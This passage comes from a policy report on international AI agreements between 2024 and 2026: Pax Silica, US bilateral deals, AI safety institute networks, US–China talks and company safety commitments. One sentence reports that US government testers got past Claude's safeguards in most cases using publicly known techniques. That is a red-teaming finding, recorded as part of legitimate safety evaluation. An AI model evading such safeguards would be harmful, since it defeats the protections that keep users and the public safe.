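Marcos presumably meant that nobody had agreed to any provisions, since a draft exists. He used the point to dismiss protesters, who fear environmental damage and the displacement of farmers and about 200 indigenous Aeta residents. Smith (2026) replies in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that people cannot comment meaningfully on an agreement they cannot read, and supports the protesters' demand that Manila publish the draft.

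Timing is another weakness. If the two sides sign in December 2026, the two-year planning period will end in late 2028, after Marcos has left office. The Next Web points out that Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term and that their successors have reversed investment deals before.

### The US–UAE working group

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to set up their working group in May 2025, seven months before the Pax Silica coalition existed. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* sets out plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a five-gigawatt cluster. It gives the two governments 30 days to set up the working group to "implement, monitor and assess progress".

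The group first met in April 2026, about ten months after the deadline, according to The National's report on the San Francisco signing. In March 2026, Helberg was still announcing talks in Washington and recalling that the 2025 partnership had called for such a group, according to The National (2026).

The framework adds access to computing power to the declaration, along with something close to a security duty. The data centre is to be built "while meeting robust US security standards". The governments did not name the standards in the framework, but the phrase has some force because the most advanced American chips cannot be exported to the Emirates without a licence. When the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. A company that breaks the conditions of a licence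 breaks American law and can lose its supply of chips.

Middle East AI News reported that the Emirates has since proposed going further with an "assurance platform" for Pax Silica. The platform would let partners verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. No other partner seems to have made such a specific security proposal. The Emirates has a clear reason to make one, since American officials have long worried that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China. The platform would track chips rather than protect model weights, although a thief would also need chips to run stolen weights.

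### Agreements between AI institutes

The agreements that followed Bletchley are more technical and have produced more. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum linking their two new AI safety institutes. At Bletchley, governments had agreed only that someone should test frontier models. The two institutes planned a common approach to testing, exchanges of staff and information, and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model.

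The two institutes did more than they had promised. In November 2024 they published joint results from pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known techniques. The memorandum gave the two teams a way to divide the work and compare findings, but it gave neither institute a right to see unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI granted that access in separate agreements with the institutes.

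The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a larger group with ten members including the EU, achieved less in the same month. It held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists a joint mission statement, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a statement on risk assessment and a first joint test. The members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. This was a sensible choice for a first attempt because no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased product, but it also shows how much further two partners could take joint testing.

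Britain signed similar agreements with Canada in May 2024 and Singapore that November, covering shared research and testing. Both have led to some work. Canada's institute backed the Alignment Project, a British research fund launched in 2025, and Singapore helped lead the network's tests of AI agents that year.

The US–UK partnership has continued through changes of government and institute names in both countries. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The British institute still had its special access to American models in September 2026. None of these agreements obliges anyone to protect model weights. The institutes test what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, which helps prevent misuse but not theft.

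### The technology deals of 2025

In the autumn of 2025 the Trump administration signed non-binding memorandums, called "technology prosperity deals", with three allies. All three became founding signatories of Pax Silica that December. The deals therefore prepared for the declaration rather than extending it, and Japan and the United States referred back to theirs just before the summit.

| Partner | Signed | Main subjects | Security content | Where it stands |
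|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18 September 2025 | AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technology | CAISI and the AI Security Institute to work on standards and on understanding advanced models | Washington suspended it in December 2025; how much has restarted is unclear |
| Japan | 28 October 2025 | AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, fusion, space | Institute cooperation; research security; enforcement of existing technology controls | No known suspension |
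| South Korea | 29 October 2025 | AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, 6G, space | Much the same as Japan's | No known suspension |

The passage on the institutes links directly back to Bletchley. It renews the 2024 partnership with Britain and sets up similar ones with the Japanese and Korean institutes, but with "secure AI innovation" as the purpose. The clauses on technology controls in the Japanese and Korean deals come closest to a security duty, but in them the partners only intend to enforce rules they already have.

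The British deal is the most instructive because it ran into trouble. The two governments had written that it would take effect alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 American officials halted the technology talks, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards, neither of which concerns AI. A bilateral text can thus make security cooperation depend on an unrelated dispute, which is much less likely among ten or twenty signatories who are not all involved in it. However, the institutes seem to have kept working together, perhaps because they already had their own memorandum.

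### Ship boarding under the Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments have used the same method outside AI for two decades. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. That September, eleven states issued a non-binding Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris, and more than a hundred have since endorsed it.

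The endorsers promise only to "seriously consider" letting foreign navies search their ships, which is the hardest question they face. The United States then signed binding agreements on such searches with the states that mattered most. Liberia signed first, in February 2004, and Panama signed in May. They run two of the largest shipping registries in the world, mostly for foreign owners. By 2010, the United States had signed nine more agreements, with the Marshall Islands, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Mongolia, the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

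Under the Liberian agreement, an American crew that suspects a ship asks Liberia to confirm the ship's registration and permit a search. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board. The agreement turns the declaration's promise to consider requests seriously into a deadline, after which silence counts as consent. Liberia has the same rights over American ships, though it is unlikely to use them often. By 2004, US officials estimated that these agreements, together with the fleets of other partners, covered about half of the world's merchant tonnage.

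The effect is harder to establish, since governments keep most interdictions secret and no boarding under any of the eleven agreements is well documented. The best-known use came in 2011, when the United States suspected that the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize, was carrying missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize gave permission to board, but the captain repeatedly refused a US destroyer's requests. The Americans chose not to board by force, and the ship returned to North Korea. The initiative's most famous success, the diversion of the *BBC China* with centrifuge parts for Libya in October 2003, needed no such agreement because the German owner cooperated. Some officials have disputed whether that diversion was part of the initiative.

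### The Prague Proposals and 5G

The other precedent is closer to AI in its subject. In May 2019 officials from 32 countries met in Prague to discuss the security of 5G mobile networks. The main concern was the Chinese supplier Huawei, but the Prague Proposals name no company or country. The Czech chair issued them as its own statement, so participants did not have to sign. The proposals advise governments to consider, among other things, how much influence a foreign state might have over a supplier.

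The United States then took the proposals to individual European governments. Romania signed a memorandum in August 2019 and Poland signed a joint declaration in September. Estonia, Latvia, the Czech Republic, Slovenia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Bulgaria, North Macedonia and Kosovo followed by the end of October 2020. The eleven texts are very similar and, unlike the boarding agreements, are political commitments. The signatories would ask whether a foreign government controls a supplier without oversight by independent courts, whether the supplier's ownership is transparent, and whether it has a record of ethical conduct. Huawei could hardly meet these criteria, so the texts did not need to name it.

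Some governments then put this into law. In May 2020, Estonia's parliament passed rules on approving telecoms equipment. Romania's 2021 law uses criteria very close to those in its memorandum and requires suppliers to get government authorization. Poland signed at about the same time as Romania but still had no comparable law at the end of 2025.

The effect of the declarations is hard to isolate. In January 2020 the EU recommended that its members restrict high-risk suppliers, so several of these governments would have considered restrictions anyway. Britain and Sweden banned Huawei from their 5G networks in 2020 without signing such a declaration with the United States. The declarations at least gave sympathetic officials a text to copy. The Romanian law is the best evidence of an effect, because its wording matches the declaration's so closely.

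### Who decides what the principles mean

Critics call this a hub-and-spoke pattern because each partner has a link to the strongest state but not to the others. Europeans worried that Washington's reading of the San Francisco draft would become everyone's. That worry is stronger here because each partner negotiates alone, often without seeing what the others accepted. The Elcano Royal Institute makes this point about Europe, arguing that the United States prefers a fragmented continent because it is easier to manage. Smith adds that decisions about who supplies the inputs and what host governments may require are already a form of AI governance, made before any regulator examines a model.

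Events in June 2026 partly support the objection. That month, 35 governments signed a statement about expanding access to AI, while the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The National, the department was concerned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative said Pax Silica was built on the understanding that critical technologies would be protected. The partners had signed no text that said so, though the representative may be right. Helberg argued that careful release protects "friends and partners" from attack. That aim is reasonable, but Washington pursued it on its own judgement.

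The case for bilateral agreements is that they are faster and go deeper. Liberia accepted a two-hour deadline for answering requests five months after eleven governments had agreed only to consider them, and more than a hundred endorsers have never matched that deadline. Two institutes tested unreleased models, while ten institutes tested a model that was already public. Weaker partners can also refuse terms. The Philippines refused to grant immunity or accept American law, and the United States kept negotiating.

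Speed and depth seem to be advantages of bilateral agreements, but they don't by themselves produce a common minimum. The boarding agreements and the 5G declarations came close to one because the United States offered every country nearly the same text. Its AI agreements follow no common template. The United Arab Emirates faces security conditions on its chips, India accepted a pledge on regulation, and the Philippines has a draft that nobody outside government has read.

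Ownership also weakens the analogy between ships and models. Washington needed Liberia's signature because the suspect cargo might travel under Liberia's flag, but most of the frontier models worth stealing belong to American companies. An agreement that binds only the partner therefore doesn't change how well those models are guarded. A partner could ask for something in return, such as a promise that developers will meet a stated security level before their weights go to a data centre on its soil. The Emirates, with five gigawatts to offer, is probably in the best position to ask.

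## What states outside a declaration do

A bilateral agreement reaches only a government that wants something from the stronger partner. Only sixteen governments are certain to have signed either the Paris or the San Francisco declaration of November 2026, which leaves more than 170 members of the United Nations outside both. Some non-signatories sign later, some endorse the ideas by another route, and others join rival groups as well. China has founded its own group. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most frontier models.

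### Joining later

By early February 2026, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Greece had joined the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, according to Lin (2026) in *Lai*. India, Sweden, Finland and the Philippines followed before the second summit. The largest group joined at that summit, in Washington in June. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, put the new total at 24 and name ten newcomers: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, spoke of nine, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Greece may explain the difference, since it wasn't new in June if it had signed by February. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard counted 26 signatories in November but did not name the latest ones.

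Governments rarely explain why they join a declaration, but they can have practical reasons. At the June summit the United States presented PaxPass, a platform that would verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. Tanner and colleagues explain that it would start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and, if that works, expand to other Pax Silica economies. Panama had only just signed the declaration. A port that competes with Panama's for shipments of chips or minerals would have some reason to want its government to join. Washington has set aside up to $50 million for the platform, a small sum for a shipping system but more than the declaration itself offers.

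France is the best-known sceptic. It reportedly called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it conflicted with the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology. This account comes from *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews. Global Times has an obvious interest in European disagreement, but France's request for guarantees before the Commission signed also suggests it had reservations. The Commission signed on behalf of the whole Union, so the declaration covers France despite its criticism, but France has not signed in its own name as Germany, Greece and the Netherlands have.

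In its defence, the Commission said that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force and would not interfere with the EU's own decisions. Tao also quotes Ding Chun, a European studies professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warns that Europe could face American rules that apply beyond American borders and have to buy more American technology. Ding also dismisses the declaration as an unenforceable geopolitical gesture. These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because an unenforceable text cannot by itself make Europe buy anything, and American export rules apply to American chips in Europe whether or not the EU signs. Ding's worry makes more sense if it is about later agreements, which European governments also feared when they asked for changes to the San Francisco draft.

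Joining late is formally the strongest response a non-signatory can make, but signing does not necessarily change a state's policies. For most of the June group, there has been little time to see whether it has.

### Taiwan's endorsement

Although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, it has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration on AI supply chains. On 27 January 2026, Taiwanese and American officials signed a separate joint statement in which they "endorse the principles" of the declaration and promise to deepen their economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". They signed it at one of their regular economic dialogues, as Hou (2026) reported in *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*.

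The form follows from Taiwan's diplomatic position. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and most important backer, but the two have no formal diplomatic ties, as Free Malaysia Today's *US calls Taiwan ‘vital partner’ after high-level tech, AI talks* (2026) notes. Most of the other signatories don't recognize Taiwan as a state either, and China objects when governments treat it as one. A list of countries that included Taiwan would have created a problem for nearly all the others. The Netherlands, for example, joined Pax Silica in June, and in November its foreign minister assured his Chinese hosts in Beijing that the Dutch one-China policy would not change, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

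American and Taiwanese officials had already found ways for Taiwan to support joint declarations without settling whether it is a state. In October 2016 a group of countries issued a declaration on exports of armed drones, and Taiwan published its own statement of support. The American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of an embassy without being one, praised that statement in *AIT Welcomes Taiwan’s Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*. In August 2020 the institute and its Taiwanese counterpart signed a text on 5G security "on behalf of their respective authorities", according to the institute's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020). The word "authorities" is useful because it leaves open whether both are governments of states.

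Taiwan's diplomatic status may not fully explain why it didn't sign. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg asked a Taiwanese reporter for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". According to Lin, he also said Taiwan might sign later if there were "a mutual coming of the minds on the text". That suggests a disagreement about wording, though he didn't describe it. When Taiwan endorsed the principles a month later, Helberg called this a "major milestone" but gave no date for full entry.

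In practice, endorsing the declaration seems to differ little from signing it so far. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025), Helberg insisted that Taiwan had been present at every session where its presence would be expected to matter. Isabel Hou, its deputy minister of digital affairs, represented Taiwan at the June summit as a "non-signatory participant". Because the declaration creates no legal obligations, Taiwan has accepted about as much by endorsing it as others did by signing.

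The gap could widen if Pax Silica begins to write operating rules. President Lai Ching-te said in February that Taiwan and the United States were setting up working groups, but these are separate from the ones the San Francisco signatories plan to establish. The joint statement promises coordination with the other signatories, but none of them signed it. If the San Francisco groups agree on how to screen chip exports, Taiwan might have to apply rules it had no part in writing, or rely on Washington to speak for it.

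### Belonging to both sides

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and also belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July, according to The Standard. Kazakhstan has a long border with China and reasons to want American investment, so joining both is a fairly natural choice. Doing so also has few drawbacks at present, because the Pax Silica signatories did not promise to avoid other groups, and a government can endorse both diverse supply chains and wider access to AI.

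The arrangement would be harder to maintain if either side asked for exclusive commitments. If the United States wanted its partners to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in their data centres, for example, Kazakhstan could no longer satisfy both sides by signing declarations. Nothing suggests that Washington has made such a request through Pax Silica, but in November it restricted such remote access through its own export rules.

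Some governments belong to one group but keep talking to the other. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, the prime ministers of Australia and Singapore, Anthony Albanese and Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI safety and governance, and that Wong spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Singapore also wants to be able to work with both American and Chinese AI systems.

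Neither Australia nor Singapore has broken anything it signed. The San Francisco signatories named no hostile state and didn't rule out cooperation with China. Both governments had also backed the Call for Control, and a safety dialogue with Beijing is arguably a way of acting on it. Trump himself met Xi that same week.

The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers also issued a consensus statement, on 25 November 2026, despite their countries' more difficult history. American restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling its newest chipmaking machines to China, and in 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip manufacturer. World Journal reports that the ministers recognized a need for international cooperation on AI's opportunities and risks, supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI, and agreed to keep talking about semiconductors. The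 Netherlands had already signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

Trade explains part of this. The Standard cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70%. A government that wants to depend less on China for gallium or graphite will still have to buy from it for years while other refineries are built, so it has good reason to keep relations civil.

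### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's response has gone furthest. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, whose leaders' meeting the United States skipped. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. By November it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Most members were from the developing world.

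WAICO has different members from Pax Silica and, unlike Pax Silica, has a founding agreement and is meant to be a permanent organization. This structure gives China a place to develop common positions without waiting for the next summit. It doesn't in itself make WAICO more effective, since a new organization can spend years on staffing and procedure.

WAICO's stated aims are also different. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for international cooperation on innovation, under the slogan "AI for All". The Standard describes its purpose as inclusive governance that prevents Western technology companies from monopolizing AI. At the same Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan on AI cooperation that covers security governance as one of eight areas, along with areas such as computing and open ecosystems. There is no sign yet that WAICO's members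 have agreed on how to test a frontier model or guard its weights.

Many governments may find a promise of access more attractive than a declaration on security, because their countries have few data centres and no frontier developers whose models need guarding. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, its organizers asked governments, companies, researchers and civic groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most of the other groups put safety first.

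Beijing has objected to the American coalition in fairly general terms. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the San Francisco Declaration could affect the coming Trump–Xi meeting. According to VOA, she replied that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups. She added that the two governments were still in contact about the meeting, so her objection was not a threat.

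The complaint that Pax Silica is closed is partly fair. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country, but China could hardly join a group formed largely to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. Still, the coalition grew from seven signatories to about 26 in a year, so "closed" is an exaggeration. China also now has its own group, WAICO, though Beijing could reply that WAICO welcomes countries from both camps and cite Kazakhstan as evidence.

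China used harsher language about American export controls, which are binding. On 4 December another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain" (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). The United States had just tightened its rules against chip smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting high-end chips through data centres in third countries. Those restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, which a non-binding declaration signed by ten governments has probably not done.

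The Standard compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, then gives several reasons why the comparison fails. The strongest is that NATO members promised to defend one another, while Pax Silica's signatories have no comparable duty. Also, no country belonged to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact at the same time.

### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration but joined neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. BetaKit noted that both were absent from the Paris list but reported no reason from either government. Neither seems to have explained its decision about these texts, so their reasons have to be inferred from their general statements.

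After his September summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed watching. With these views, he would be unlikely to sign a call for mandatory testing and a new international institution. His refusal to sign the milder Paris Call is harder to explain this way. The administration may have objected to the principle or to following a French initiative, or it may have preferred to deal with American companies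 itself.

Some evidence supports the last possibility. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models need attention and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what officials should do with those 30 days beyond identifying which models are covered.

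The administration also has an accord with the companies. On 3 December its AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. They also promised a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

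On paper, this accord is more than the Paris signatories obtained from developers. It has dates, and it includes Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. But it is a national arrangement, so Canadian or Norwegian officials have no part in it and may never see the auditor's findings. The American case suggests that a government that has not signed a declaration may still be acting on AI security.

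China's absence is more puzzling given the declaration's content. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump at Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The leaders behind the Call for Control want almost exactly that. China may have disliked the call for mandatory outside testing, which could mean foreign experts examining Chinese models. It may also have seen no advantage in endorsing a European text while setting up WAICO, or the organizers may not have pressed it to sign. Beijing's remark about exclusive groupings doesn't settle why China stayed out, because it concerned San Francisco, and the Call for Control is addressed to all UN members.

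### What the US–China talks have produced

China and the United States have preferred to talk to each other directly. In May 2026, after Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had discussed AI's risks and benefits, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned to meet again by the end of November.

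A warning channel between the United States and China has the fairly narrow purpose of preventing mistaken retaliation. If an AI system attacked a power grid, the victim might suspect the other government and retaliate before anyone knew whether a state had ordered the attack. A quick message could stop this. Neither side has to reveal how its models work, which is important because they accuse each other of threatening national security through AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cyber security, despite accusations of AI theft.

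Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their summit later that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described his aims for the next meeting, where he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, according to VOA, the incident channel agreed in September was still not working, and senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

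The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This was the most specific result of the meeting, but neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The same article recalls that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. The agreement Bessent described covers far more kinds of military action, but what it would require is less clear. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or approves each strike separately.

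Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had argued that rules would help China catch up. It also reported that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Public result by early December 2026 |
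|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | A direct channel for serious incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September; not working in mid-November |
| Testing models before release | Officials expect to exchange good practice | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, in general terms | No published exchange |
| Military decisions | People always involved; no autonomous major action | AI should remain under human control | No joint text and no way to check |
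| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | The two countries should prevent AI security risks together | No content or date |

The columns for the two governments differ in every row, and their accounts have differed before. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, which politely avoids agreeing. Some caution is therefore reasonable when only one side reports an understanding, as is the case for military decisions.

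The second AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. No public account of its outcome had appeared by early December. It may still have gone well, since officials have good reasons to keep an incident channel confidential while they set it up. So far, the Shenzhen summit has produced an oral understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails, but nothing public on testing.

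The talks have one advantage over the multilateral declarations in that they include the two governments with authority over most frontier developers. An alert from Beijing to Washington could matter more in an emergency than a repository set up by the six Paris signatories. But other countries would learn about an incident only if one of those two governments chose to tell them.

### Copying a principle or already agreeing with it

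Supporters of a declaration can cite non-signatories that act as it recommends as evidence that its principles are spreading. A state's policy supports that claim only if it came after the declaration. The evidence is much stronger if the policy also borrows the declaration's wording or structure, or if officials name the declaration as their source. If none of this is true, it is more likely that the government already held a similar view.

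Timing rules out most of the possible examples of a declaration influencing a state outside it. The American scheme for pre-release access to models dates from June, five months before the Paris signatories promised to support independent evaluation. Taiwan began requiring licences for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Xi's language about human control came after the Call for Control, but he had accepted the principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier.

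China's planned export controls pass the timing test but probably not the others. According to A News, Beijing has proposed restrictions on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and are capable of hacking. Pax Silica's signatories want similar controls on their own sensitive technologies. But China has regulated technology exports for decades, and it has criticized the coalition rather than citing it. The simplest explanation is that China wants to keep some of its valuable technology from rivals. The US accord with developers raises a similar doubt. It overlaps with the Paris Call, and its milestones came a few weeks later, but the White House statement did not mention the call.

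Taiwan's joint statement is the only clear case of a non-signatory explicitly accepting a declaration's principles. The link is certain because the statement names the declaration. But the statement is an endorsement, not a law, and nobody has identified a Taiwanese rule that exists because of it.

There is no well-documented case of a non-signatory copying a principle from one of these declarations into its national law. This is weak evidence that it won't happen, because the Paris and San Francisco texts were less than a month old in early December and legislation usually takes much longer. Such copying would also be hard to recognize, because a country could pass almost any law on port security and either claim or deny that it was following the San Francisco Declaration.

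Missile export controls show what stronger evidence would look like. In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement with common export guidelines and a detailed list of equipment. China never became a member, but in 1992 it promised the United States that it would observe the guidelines in return for an end to American sanctions. In August 2002 it issued its own missile export regulations, with a control list that closely resembled the regime's. Anyone could compare the two lists item by item, which is not possible with a phrase like "sensitive technologies". The United States still continued to sanction Chinese companies for missile-related sales after that.

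## Whether signatories keep their promises

Promises about AI are usually vaguer than missile control lists. Those made in autumn 2026 are only weeks old, so the usable evidence comes from promises that governments and companies made between 2018 and 2024. Signatories have mostly produced the documents and held the meetings they promised, but they have done much less that would hold back a dangerous model.

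### What governments delivered after Bletchley and Seoul

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest success. At Bletchley, governments backed a shared scientific review of what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm. Britain commissioned it and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. All three versions came out shortly before that year's summit: an interim report in May 2024, days before Seoul, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. About a hundred experts worked on each full report, and some thirty countries nominated advisers. This was a fairly easy promise to keep, since the report recommends no policies and no government has to act on its findings.

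Governments also kept their promise to link their AI institutes. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to make the institutes' technical work compatible. The institutes launched their network six months later. In its founding text, available from the Canadian government as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they wrote that they were building on the Seoul statement.

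The network has since run more joint tests. In the second, described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Of the ten members, only the United States is not listed as a participant. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

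In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to changing priorities. The change may also have helped keep the United States in, since Washington had already dropped the word from its own institute's name. All ten members were still listed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, and they had finished their first guidance document by then.

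According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), that document explains to outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep logs, and draw out a model's full ability so that a test doesn't underrate it. The members plan to write more, especially on agents. This work is slow but useful, because two institutes that follow the guidance should get similar results from the same model.

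Governments have still not produced the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The network's guidance helps evaluators measure a dangerous ability but doesn't specify what level is unacceptable. A companion piece from the French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision that a test should inform, but governments have not settled what that decision would be for severe risks.

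Ministers could argue that they kept their word, because they had only planned to develop proposals. The Paris signatories promised a common framework for risk management in November 2026 without mentioning the unfinished thresholds. A likely reason for the delay is that a threshold could one day oblige a government to call a model from one of its own companies too dangerous to release, whereas a report and a network need only money and staff.

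### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included the leading American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China (now Z.ai), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they couldn't, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to explain publicly what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing the risks.

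Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it evaluates and manages severe risks, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This was the only promise with a deadline. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR also keeps a list of which companies have published frameworks. The table combines an early version of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with a count from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

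| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by about the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| A framework, but later than the others | Nvidia |
| Something narrower than a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

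Eleven of the twenty companies had therefore published at least a draft on time or nearly so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, covers seven signatories of the Seoul commitments. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one. That would not meet its Seoul commitment, which was to publish a framework.

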